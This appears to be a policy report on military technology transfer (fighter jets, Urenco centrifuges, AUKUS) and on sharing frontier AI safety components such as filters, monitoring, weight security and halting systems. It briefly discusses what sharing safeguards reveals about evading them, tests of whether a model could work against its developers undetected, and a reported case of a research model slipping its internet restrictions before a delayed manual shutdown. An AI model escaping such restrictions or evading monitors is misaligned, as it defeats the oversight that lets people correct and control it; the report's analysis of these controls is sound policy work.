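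American officials doubted that Japan could develop the software, which they considered the only serious technical obstacle to a first flight. The US Air Force offered to try it out on American test aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly replied that they needed no help. The first prototype flew in 1995, about two years later than planned. According to GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft*, Japan's cabinet approved production of 130 aircraft, by then called the F-2. Japan eventually built fewer than 100.

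The refusal did not stop Japan from writing the software, though Japan was well prepared, having flown a trainer with experimental computerised controls in the 1980s. The work gave Japanese engineers experience they would have missed if Lockheed had done it. American companies probably lost some orders as a result of the refusal. A Pentagon official told GAO that Japan generally chose American suppliers when Washington was willing to transfer some technology, and Japanese ones otherwise. By 1992 the estimated development cost had risen by 70 per cent, from 165 billion to 280 billion yen. GAO did not say how much of the increase was due to the software.

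The partners also argued about who owned the results. Japan had to hand over, free of charge, any technology essentially derived from American data, but could charge for technology it had developed independently. In December 1993 it asked to have 12 items reclassified as its own, including the flight-control software, which it had written because it could not get the American code. The United States agreed to four of the 12.

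Japan was also supposed to pass know-how to the United States. Mitsubishi taught Lockheed to make the aircraft's new composite wing, and the Americans received thousands of Japanese technical documents. But GAO found little sign that anyone outside Lockheed and the Air Force's F-16 office had seen them. Programme officials said some American engineers were sceptical of technology developed abroad. The senior partner in a joint project can also fail to learn from the other if it never assigns anyone to do so.

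Japan's later record is mixed. A Mitsubishi official said the FS-X had confirmed that the company's engineers could integrate an aircraft as well as Lockheed's could. Japan flew a small stealth demonstrator, the X-2, in 2016, but it has not since built an operational fighter alone and chose partners for its next one, GCAP. In 2023 Mitsubishi abandoned a regional airliner after years of trouble getting safety regulators to certify it. The FS-X, as a military project, had given the company little practice at civil certification.

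GAO relied mainly on interviews with officials and companies, many of whom had a stake in its findings. The Pentagon objected that GAO had exaggerated the American contribution to Japan's skills, and GAO replied that it had not tried to measure that contribution.

### South Korea's KF-21 and Indonesia's share

South Korea also got less technology than it had hoped for. When it ordered 40 F-35s in 2014, Lockheed Martin offered technology for the country's own fighter project, now called the KF-21. In April 2015 the US government refused export licences for four of the 25 technologies South Korea had requested. The four were for integrating an advanced radar, an infrared search sensor, a targeting camera and a radar jammer. They were among the hardest to develop, so the other 21 did little to make up for them.

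South Korea developed its own versions of technologies for its KF-21 fighter, including the radar. Hanwha Systems, a Korean company, built the radar with the state's defence research agency, and the Israeli company Elta helped to test it. The KF-21 first flew in July 2022. South Korea still depends on the United States for the engine, an American design that it builds under licence.

South Korea had begun preparing for this well before the refusal in 2015. After manufacturing F-16s, it developed the T-50 jet trainer with Lockheed Martin, which contributed the wings and flight controls. The T-50 flew in 2002, so South Korea already had engineers who had taken a supersonic aircraft from drawings to flight.

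Indonesia was South Korea's junior partner in the KF-21 fighter jet programme. It agreed to pay about 1.6 trillion of the project's 8.1 trillion won, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia to cut contribution to South Korea fighter jet project* (2025). In exchange, it was to receive a prototype and a transfer of technology. It repeatedly missed payments, and in 2024 it proposed paying only 600 billion won, about 7 per cent of the total, and receiving less technology.

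South Korea accepted Indonesia's reduced contribution in August 2024. An official explained that South Korea would limit the technology transfer to the value of that contribution, and that Indonesia would have to pay more if the technology and the prototype together were worth more (Daum's *DAPA approves plan to reduce Indonesia's financial contribution to KF-21 fighter project*). Applying this limit fairly requires putting a price on the know-how. The value of what an engineer learns in a year of training is much harder to calculate than the cost of the training, and South Korea has a strong incentive to set that value high.

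The two countries signed the revised agreement in June 2025. KED Global's *Seoul agrees to reduce Jakarta's KF-21 cost share by two thirds* (2025) reported that the countries would decide what technology to transfer after development was complete. By then the design work, from which Indonesian engineers could learn most, would be over. A plan to build 48 aircraft in Indonesia was still in effect in 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024), but Indonesian engineers would mainly learn manufacturing from it.

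Relations inside the design offices had also deteriorated. Lao News Agency's *Republic of Korea, Indonesia finalize deal to cut Jakarta's payments* attributes part of the delay in signing to a police investigation into suspected technology theft by Indonesian engineers at the KF-21's manufacturer. Colleagues are unlikely to explain much to someone they suspect of theft. Indonesia had once been a more capable partner. It flew an airliner of its own design in 1995 but abandoned the project after the Asian financial crisis, and many of the engineers left.

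### Brazil's Gripen programme

Learning was a main reason Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab's Gripen fighter over aircraft from Boeing and Dassault in 2013. It later ordered 36. The economist Marcos José Barbieri Ferreira told Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, that Boeing and Dassault were offering established technology, whereas Brazilians could help create something new with the Gripen.

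Brazil then lost part of this advantage by waiting to sign the contract. Fernando Abrahão, a colonel who had managed the fighter selection, told the magazine that the delay limited Brazilian industry's part in developing the aircraft. Swedish engineers had kept working in the meantime. Brazilians had more to do on the two-seat version, which Brazil wanted and Sweden had not ordered.

Saab's *The evolution of the Gripen NG technology transfer program* describes plans for more than 350 Brazilians to take part in over 60 projects lasting up to 24 months, including on-the-job training in Sweden. The first 50 engineers arrived in October 2015. Saab reported that they returned a year later to a new design centre at the aircraft maker Embraer's site in São Paulo state, and that about ten Saab engineers went with them. This was sensible because the Brazilians could still ask for help when a problem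 at home differed from those they had seen in Sweden. Saab and Embraer have since opened a Gripen assembly line at the same site (Shephard Media's *Embraer, Saab inaugurate Gripen production line in Brazil*).

The Brazilian company AEL Sistemas also developed a large cockpit display for Brazil's aircraft, and Sweden later adopted it for its own. Sweden's decision is better evidence of ability than any count of trainees, because Sweden was free to choose another display. But AEL belongs to the Israeli company Elbit, so some of the know-how may have come from Israel.

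Most of the published evidence about the Gripen programme comes from Saab and consists of figures for people trained and projects started. Independent evaluations of such transfers are rare and tend to be made early in a programme. *Science, technology and innovation for defense in Brazil* (Pedone, 2017) assessed the intended and preliminary results of two Brazilian defence programmes. A better test would be whether Brazilian engineers can make a major change to the Gripen without Saab's help, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

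Brazil has benefited from joint design before. In the 1980s Embraer did about 30 per cent of the work on the AMX, a light attack jet it developed with two Italian companies, and in the 1990s it produced a successful regional airliner. Embraer has credited the AMX with some of that success, although it was selling its own turboprop airliners before the AMX flew.

### India's exit from the Russian fighter

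India and Russia spent 11 years trying to develop a stealth fighter based on what became Russia's Su-57. Jane's reported that Indian officials told a Russian delegation in April 2018 that India was withdrawing, and attributed the decision to lasting disagreements over cost and technological capabilities. The Diplomat (2018) noted that neither government had yet publicly confirmed the withdrawal.

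India had expected its engineers to help design the fighter. The National Interest's *Russia and India Had Big Plans to Build a Deadly Stealth Fighter* cites complaints leaked from India in 2014 that Indian technicians could not enter Russian research sites or see the flight computer's source code. Without the code, India could not have upgraded the software on its own. The War Zone's *It's no surprise India finally ditched its stealth fighter program with Russia* reports that Russia also repeatedly refused to give full access to the mission software.

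Yury Slyusar, the head of Russia's United Aircraft Corporation, denied in August 2018 that India was leaving the project. He said no other country would transfer as much technology as Russia was prepared to, according to *Fifth Generation Fighter Aircraft (FGFA)* (2018). Most of the Indian complaints came from anonymous officials during a negotiation, so they may have overstated the refusals. The aircraft had also become less attractive because its new engine was years from production and Russia had cut its own planned order from 150 to 12.

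India therefore left without an aircraft and apparently with little new know-how. It is now developing its own stealth fighter, the AMCA. In February 2025 Russian officials again offered India the Su-57, this time with local production and technology that could help with the AMCA (Raghuraman and Sidhu 2025).

An earlier Indian project shows that a project can succeed even when a partner withholds software. In the 1990s, Indian engineers were developing flight controls for the Tejas, a light fighter, with help from Lockheed Martin. The United States ended that help after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The engineers finished the software themselves, and the Tejas flew in January 2001. Like Japan with the FS-X, India already had a team working on the problem, whereas its engineers had hardly any access to the work on the Russian project.

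### Urenco's sealed centrifuges

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium, which means concentrating the isotope that reactors use as fuel. Urenco never promised to teach its customers how to make its gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The same machines can produce material for bombs, so Urenco's founders had a much better reason for secrecy than most suppliers. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

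France wanted centrifuges to replace an old plant that used enormous amounts of electricity. Its state-owned nuclear company, Areva (now Orano), bought half of Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes Urenco's centrifuges. Urenco transferred its know-how to ETC, and Urenco and Areva both got licences to use the technology (Carnegie Endowment, 2013).

The treaty governing the deal, which appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005), requires the four governments to ensure that shareholders get no access to classified information by virtue of their shares, so even a half-owner gains no right to see classified designs. According to an article republished by the French anti-nuclear group Sortir du nucléaire, Urenco was not worried about losing its technological lead because the French plant would be a "black box", the same model Russia had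 used when it built three centrifuge plants in China.

France did get strong rights to supply. ETC must provide as many centrifuges as each owner certifies it needs, and the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers in their territories. In return, the governments may not support commercial centrifuge research outside ETC unless they have first offered the project to ETC and it has declined. They must also help ETC obtain any centrifuge technology that its customers' plants generate. These terms let ETC keep learning from its customers and create legal obstacles for any customer that wants to become a rival.

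The United States accepted similar terms for Urenco's plant in New Mexico. A 1992 agreement limits the technology, the enriched uranium and any nuclear material made with that uranium to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, examined whether an American power station could burn the uranium while producing tritium, a gas used in warheads. The agreement can be read either way, because its definition of special nuclear material does not include tritium. The Department of Energy has consistently held that only uranium enriched with American technology may be used to produce tritium.

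The United States therefore has a large modern enrichment plant on its own soil but cannot use it for its weapons. It has been paying the American company BWXT to build a pilot plant for military enrichment, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). A later treaty, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty Series No. 31 (2012)* (2012), sets similar limits for further American plants. Centrifuge technology from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands may leave the United States only for one or more of those countries, and technology from France only for France.

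Britain is better placed because it was a founder of Urenco. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to support the production of reactor fuel for defence. The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that when the company was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use its technology for national defence, and that Urenco was obliged to cooperate. The Netherlands, Germany or France could still try to block the supply of centrifuges through their representatives at ETC, though the International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks the project will probably go ahead.

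France's arrangement could suit an AI partner that wants reliable service and does not aim to become a developer. But because models go out of date quickly, the right to supply would have to cover successor models. The dispute over tritium shows why a clause that restricts a model's answers, and any model trained on them, should state whether it also covers software or research produced with those models.

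| Case | What the supplier promised | What it withheld | What the recipient could later build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, FS-X | F-16 design data | Flight-control code | Its own flight-control software and a stealth demonstrator |
| South Korea, KF-21 | Technology in return for buying F-35s | Four key technologies | Its own fighter, with an American-designed engine |
| Indonesia, KF-21 | A prototype and technology | Part of the technology, after Indonesia cut its payments | No fighter of its own so far |
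| Brazil, Gripen | Joint design and training | Unclear from public sources | A cockpit display that Sweden adopted. Wider ability is untested |
| India, Russian fighter | Joint development | Reportedly software code and access to research sites | Little that it can trace to the project |
| France, Urenco centrifuges | Centrifuges and the right to more | All classified design information | Nothing new in centrifuge design, as intended |

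### Offsets and the selection problem

South Korea asked for F-35 technology as an offset, a benefit that an arms seller agrees to provide to the buyer's economy in return for the order. Offsets can include factory work, investment and training as well as technology. The economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne have reviewed the results in many countries, beginning with a 2004 collection of case studies. They found that deals with offsets generally cost more than buying the same weapons without them, created few lasting jobs, and seldom transferred technology that civilian industry could use.

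Their explanation is mostly about incentives. The seller can build the cost of the offset into the price. The buyer's politicians want an impressive figure to announce, and secrecy makes the figure hard to check. Governments also give extra credit for the kinds of offset they value most. If a ministry counts training at five times its cost, a company can meet a $50 million obligation by spending $10 million on training.

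Defenders of offsets reply that governments often want them for reasons other than economic development. A government may willingly pay more for an industry that can repair its aircraft in wartime, a benefit that a study of civilian jobs won't measure. Defenders also point to countries such as South Korea, which used offsets for decades as part of a consistent plan. Both sides could be right, since Brauer and Dunne's findings are a good guide to what an ordinary buyer should expect, even if a determined state with a strong industry can sometimes succeed.

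The successes are hard to interpret, however, because the states that learned most were often already capable. American officials told GAO that before the FS-X programme, the Japanese government had given companies extensive funding to develop the aircraft's wing and radar technologies. South Korea already had the T-50 and Brazil had Embraer. These countries might have made much of the same progress with another partner, or alone.

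Suppliers' behaviour may bias the comparison the other way, because they are most careful with partners that could become competitors. Capable states therefore face more refusals, and a transfer to Japan may look less generous than one to a country that poses no threat. A fair test would compare similar recipients that got different help more or less by chance, like the Chinese steel plants whose Soviet experts went home early, but nobody has found such a test for fighter aircraft.

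Still, selection is unlikely to explain everything. American officials considered systems integration a Japanese weakness before the FS-X, and Japanese engineers then practised it for years on a real aircraft. Joint work probably helps a partner that already has a team in the field, and a state without one should probably build one before paying for a transfer.

### AUKUS Pillar II

The closest existing example of states jointly developing military AI is Pillar II of AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technologies, including AI and autonomous systems, undersea warfare and hypersonic missiles.

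The three countries held their first AI trial at Upavon in southern England in April 2023, with more than 70 people taking part. Their teams jointly developed models that recognise military targets, such as tanks, from the air. Janes reports that they then changed the models to recognise new targets while the drones were in flight. The partners also exchanged models and used them on one another's drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). A later trial in Australia tested robotic vehicles and their sensors for weaknesses, according to the UK government.

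In 2024 the partners repeated the work during a large American exercise, Project Convergence. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace while a joint AI team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft. A human operator could use the drones to find and destroy targets on the ground. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* lists government laboratories from all three countries and several British companies among the participants.

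The partners have also worked on detecting submarines. All three fly the P-8A patrol aircraft, which drops sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced plans to use common algorithms on the P-8A and other systems to process data from each country's sonobuoys. Each country can then use data from the others' sonobuoys. Flying the same aircraft makes this easier because the partners don't have to adapt the software to three different aircraft.

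In these trials, people from all three countries worked somewhat like a joint design team. Under time pressure, they had to decide together which data to use and whether a retrained model was good enough to fly. But target-recognition models are tiny compared with frontier models, and a small team can retrain one quickly, so nobody had to reveal how to manage a training run costing billions of dollars. The governments have also published very little about the results. They announced successful demonstrations without giving error rates or saying whether any partner can now do something alone that it could not do before.

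Export controls were an early obstacle. Sharing even a minor component could require an American licence, and in April 2024 the State Department had still not certified that Australia and Britain qualified for a broad exemption (Harris, 2024, *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?*). It certified them that August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. Australia's government expected the exemption to cover more than 70 per cent of the American defence exports to Australia that had required a State Department licence.

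The exemption covers only approved companies and organisations, and it excludes technologies on a US list, including much missile technology. Companies must still work out how the rules classify each item and keep records, according to Mondaq's *AUKUS*. The exemption also did not help users of commercial AI. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order cut off British and Australian users of Fable 5 along with everyone else.

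In 2025, the Pentagon surprised allied governments by reviewing the AUKUS submarine agreement. The partnership survived, and Britain's defence secretary, John Healey, called the result a "reboot" (Breaking Defense's *Hegseth, counterparts praise AUKUS commitment after arrangement survives Pentagon review* (2025)). Critics had meanwhile faulted Pillar II for slow progress, according to the National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026).

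On 30 May 2026 the three AUKUS defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", a set of sensors, weapons and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) expects deliveries to begin in 2027. The ministers also promised to widen licence-free trade. In October the partners tested autonomous and crewed systems together off southern California (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*).

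The AUKUS partners will start with equipment that each country develops separately but that fits the others' vehicles, and will move to joint development and production later (ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*). This is a practical way to deliver something by 2027, since the partners at first need to agree only on how the equipment connects. However, the 2027 deliveries will therefore show little about how well the partners pass on know-how. ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from an Australian think tank, credits Pillar II with creating important mechanisms for cooperation and experiments, but expects people to judge it by whether it delivers.

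### What a transfer clause should specify

A promise of "technology transfer" in an AI agreement would achieve little by itself, because the senior partner could fulfil it with some documents and a week of lectures. The clause should name the people who will learn and the jobs they will do. For instance, 30 engineers from the junior partner might spend 18 months in the teams that choose the data, run the training and test the model. They should have ordinary responsibilities, including night shifts, when a training run is most likely to need rescuing. The agreement should start before the partners settle the model's design. Otherwise the engineers will arrive too late for the most instructive decisions, as some Brazilian engineers did.

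The junior partner also needs access to failed training runs. A finished training recipe does not include the dozens of ideas the developer tried and dropped, or the warning signs that a run was going wrong. The clause should cover logs, settings, saved versions of the model from before and after each failure, and time with the people who dealt with it. The senior partner's companies will resist, because a list of dead ends would save a competitor a lot of money. They might agree to share the records after a few months, or to let the visiting engineers study them on site without taking copies.

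The junior partner should lead at least one training run. Its engineers would choose the data, set the schedule and decide when to stop, and the senior partner's staff would only answer questions. The run can be small. If the main run cost $6.6 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, a run at a hundredth of the scale would cost about $66 million. That is a lot for a training exercise, but Indonesia agreed to pay several times as much for its reduced share of a fighter jet project. Some problems appear only at full scale, so the junior partner's staff would still need experience of the main run.

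The clause should end with a test of whether the junior partner can work independently. An examiner trusted by both sides could give the junior partner's team a new task and a fixed amount of computing, and hide two or three faults in the data or code. The team would have to find the faults and train a model nearly as good as one that the senior partner's engineers produced on the same budget. It should take the test once with the AI agents it normally uses and once with only those it could keep if the senior partner withdrew.

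The partners could hold back some of what the junior partner pays until its team passes the test. If the team fails, the money should fund more training and a second test. It must not go back to the junior partner, because its finance ministry would then save money whenever its engineers did badly.

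## Safety-critical components of frontier AI

A senior partner that keeps its training methods secret may still want its partners to have the parts of a system that prevent disasters. If a junior partner's copy of the system helps someone attack a power grid or grow a dangerous virus, the harm may spread far beyond that partner's borders. But explaining how a safeguard works can expose what the model can do and how to get round its defences, which gives the senior partner a reason to withhold it.

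A component is safety-critical if its failure could allow severe harm. It may be part of the model or of the procedures around it. Developers already roughly agree on which components are safety-critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' published policies share several commitments, including conditions for halting development and some form of outside oversight.

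### Six components and what each one reveals

| Component | To operate it | To check it | To adapt it | What sharing could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse, such as filters and access rules | The filters, and computing power to run them | Permission to attack the model, and people who are good at it | The examples the filter learned from | Which requests get through, and which subjects worry the developer |
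| Training that shapes a model's conduct | Nothing extra, since it comes with the weights | Tests in situations that the training did not cover | The weights, the training examples and skill in post-training | How the model behaves without it, and how to train it away |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | The tests, and a version of the model with fewer safeguards | Full results, and experts who can tell a weak model from a weak test | Specialists in fields such as virology and hacking | Ways to get more out of the model, and secrets about weapons or networks |
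| Monitoring | Records of the model's activity, extra computing and staff on call | Staged misbehaviour, to see whether the monitors catch it | Access to the model's internal activity | What users are doing, and what the monitors miss |
| Protection of weights | Secure buildings, restricted networks and vetted staff | Practice break-ins | The design of the security system | How to steal the weights |
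| Means of halting a system | Authority to give the order, and a working connection | Unannounced drills | Control of the software that lets the model run | How an attacker could stop the system, or keep it from stopping |

Adapting a component usually takes much more than operating it. For example, Anthropic trained a filter in June 2026, before Fable 5 returned. A partner could have run that filter on the day they received it. To make it work equally well in Arabic or Finnish, the partner's engineers would want the examples it learned from, which amount to a collection of attacks that once worked.

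Evaluations are easy to run but hard to interpret. If a model fails to plan a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools and too little time. For this reason, many companies say they intend to test in a way that does not underestimate the model, as METR notes. A junior partner that sees only the final score cannot judge whether the test underestimated the model.

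Monitoring needs a lot of money and staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates the cost at roughly 20 per cent of the computing it monitors. At that rate, a partner that spends €100 million a year on running a model would need another €20 million to monitor it, as well as staff on duty day and night who know the model well enough to judge an alert. It would also need the model's weights, because an ordinary subscription doesn't give access to internal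 activity.

The terms OpenAI agreed with outside assessors in November 2026 are a useful guide to what checking requires. Four organisations will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Depending on the task, they get access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, partly to find out whether a model could work against its developers without being detected. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that OpenAI's chief executive had promised outsiders the same access as employees. Even these reduced terms are far better than what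 a ministry gets with a subscription, and a junior partner could ask for them.

Protecting the weights is unusual because every partner depends on all the others to do it well. A thief needs only one copy, so six well-guarded data centres do little good if a seventh is poorly guarded. A senior partner therefore has a selfish reason to teach the others about security, even if this reveals some of its own methods.

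### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Around 1960, American nuclear bombs sat on allied aircraft at European airfields, in some places with a single American soldier guarding them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the American weapons in Europe.

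The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to lock its nuclear weapons too, since a launch by a rogue Soviet officer would have been as deadly as an authorized one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech. Jeffrey Ding examines this episode and later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) draws on Ding's work and gives two reasons why the sharing was possible. Both sides could see the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

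The early devices were much like combination locks on the mechanism that armed the weapon. Once Soviet engineers knew that such a lock was practical, they could design their own. Later American locks are much harder to bypass because they are part of the warhead, and too many wrong codes can disable the weapon. An engineer can't explain how to fit one without explaining a good deal about the warhead. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, so the recipient would need long conversations with people who had done it before, and any of those conversations could stray into weapon design. Ding argues that a state can share a simple safety device even with an enemy, but that sharing a complex one depends on scientists who have learned to trust each other.

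China's experience in the 1990s fits this argument. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn, while the United States led in all three and was eager to collaborate. But the United States did not share its advanced locks. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories broke down in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

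Russia got more help in the same decade, much of it with things outside the weapon, such as fences, sensors, records of nuclear material and safer railway wagons for warheads. Pakistan got similar help after 2001. William Broad and David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million on it but had not supplied the locks. American law was an obstacle, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock would contain a secret kill switch.

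In the 1970s, American scientists partly worked around legal limits on what they could tell weapon designers in France, an ally. They let the French describe their plans and told them when they were on the wrong track. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the practice in 1989 and reported that officials called it "negative guidance". An experienced AI developer could help a partner in a similar way, by looking at its test results and saying that the model can do better, without explaining how.

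The nuclear cases are a good guide to one question about AI, which is how closely a safety measure depends on what it protects. A developer can describe access rules, incident reports and procedures for pausing a training run without discussing the model, so these measures are like fences. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity is more like an advanced lock. Engineers build it for one model, and they could hardly teach a partner to build another monitor without discussing that model in detail.

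The comparison is poor in other respects. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers made them more useful as well as better behaved, so a developer that shares a safety method may also be sharing a capability, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. A good lock also lasts for decades, while attackers may get around a filter within days. The nuclear evidence is limited to a handful of cases, all with the United States as the supplier, and politics could explain them about as well as complexity does. Washington sought better relations with Russia for much of the 1990s and had fallen out with China by the end of the decade.

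### What rivals could share, and what changes between allies

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research rival states, such as the United States and China, could safely do together. The work might make everyone's models more capable, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage. They judged four areas of research against these dangers and found verification and protocols easier to share than the other two.

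| Area | Example | Main danger between rivals | What changes between allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing a training run used | Inspectors see a data centre's security, or a rival hides a flaw in the tool so that it can cheat | Less suspicion of cheating, but still useful for checking that partners guard the weights |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Little, since allies' companies compete too |
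| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a shared research cluster | A rival misuses the chips or plants a back door | Partners can vet each other's staff |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Testers learn how to get more out of a model, or learn secrets about networks and weapons | Partners can use existing channels for secret information |

Verification is safer than evaluation because it starts from a claim that both sides already know. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model learned from, while a verifier only checks a developer's statement that it used a particular dataset. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory using only certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To prevent sabotage of the checking tools, they suggest developing them in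 the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations are riskier to share because the best testers know how to draw out a model's full ability. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A tester who shares a technique like that also shows a rival how to improve its own models. A state trying to build a dangerous capability can also use the test itself to measure its progress.

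This analysis ranks the areas by danger and leaves their benefits for later work. That omission matters for protocols, which are safe to share largely because they record what everyone already knows. A junior partner could sign every protocol on offer without getting any better at testing models.

Allies should probably prioritise different areas of cooperation than rivals do. A junior partner has most to learn from work on evaluations and infrastructure, the areas rivals have most reason to avoid. The senior partner's defence ministry usually welcomes an ally's progress, though the country's AI companies welcome it less. Sabotage by an ally is unlikely, so the bigger worry is a leak through one of its employees or a break-in.

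An alliance does not guarantee access to a partner's models. In September 2026, Washington asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. Allies also face a danger that rivals seldom do, because a rival would never rely on the other side's tests. A junior partner might use the senior partner's model, run the senior partner's evaluations on it and accept the senior partner's explanation of the results. If all three had the same blind spot, nobody in the junior partner's government would be able to notice.

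One of the more promising ideas, for rivals and allies alike, is for states to agree on standards for protecting weights and on ways for an outsider to confirm that a data centre meets them. Each state could still keep the details of its own defences secret. Countries already do this with standards for cryptographic equipment. In a joint project, these checks would give a senior partner evidence for deciding whether another state was ready to hold a copy of the weights.

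### Promises and completed work

Governments have tested AI models jointly several times. The American and British AI institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and published their findings that December. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members then included Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, ran a pilot exercise on an open-weight Meta model in November 2024. Bucknall and colleagues record that its testers used Inspect, British software for running evaluations, and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. In 2025 the network tested models in ten languages and then tested AI agents. In July 2026 Britain and the United States jointly evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3.

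The network's exercises were modest, since most of the models were open and anyone could have tested them. They were probably most useful for what they taught about testing methods. Teams found that small differences in test setup could change a model's score, which testers can learn by comparing notes on the same model. The test of o1 required more trust because a company gave two governments access to a new, closed model.

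Recent agreements mostly consist of commitments to future work. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI safety partnership first announced in May 2024. In the text, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they commit to work together on security standards, share more information and hold regular exchanges on models' capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods. For sensitive reports, they will use the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

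The wording is weaker on staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which the two governments promise only to explore. Staff exchanges are the part of the agreement most likely to pass on know-how, because a Canadian who spends a year on the British institute's testing team would see how its specialists decide that a result is wrong. The governments have published no numbers, dates or budget for such exchanges, but arranging them would make the partnership much more valuable than the text guarantees.

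The French-led Paris Call for AI safety and security is broader and looser. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Global News also counts Japan as a signatory, but Japan is not on the official list. Britain and the United States, the two governments with the most experience of testing frontier models, are not on it either.

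The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them, which could hold test results and methods for attacking models. Global News reports that they also promise early-warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Such warnings could help a small country a great deal, since an incident at an American laboratory may be the first sign of a weakness in a model that the country's own ministries use.

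However, the declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that there was nothing wrong with its content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The limit to "non-sensitive" findings is also a weakness, because whoever ran the test decides what is sensitive. The partners will therefore learn least about the most dangerous results unless they have a private channel such as the one Britain and Canada are using.

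### Who may halt a shared system

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

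Two months later the company announced a central system for halting its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job requests output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid. If someone cancels the number, the researcher's program may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model. If Control Room itself breaks down, every request fails, so a fault in the safety system cannot leave a dangerous job running.

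The 35-second delay begins only after somebody decides to act. In September the monitors worked and the hesitation came afterwards, so a faster switch alone would not have helped much. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent tests of the system or how many false alerts have stopped a job.

Inside OpenAI, a researcher or an automated monitor can issue the command to stop a job. Larger decisions are made at higher levels: under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee had four members in November 2025 and could halt a model's release. The committee's chair would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever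 used that power.

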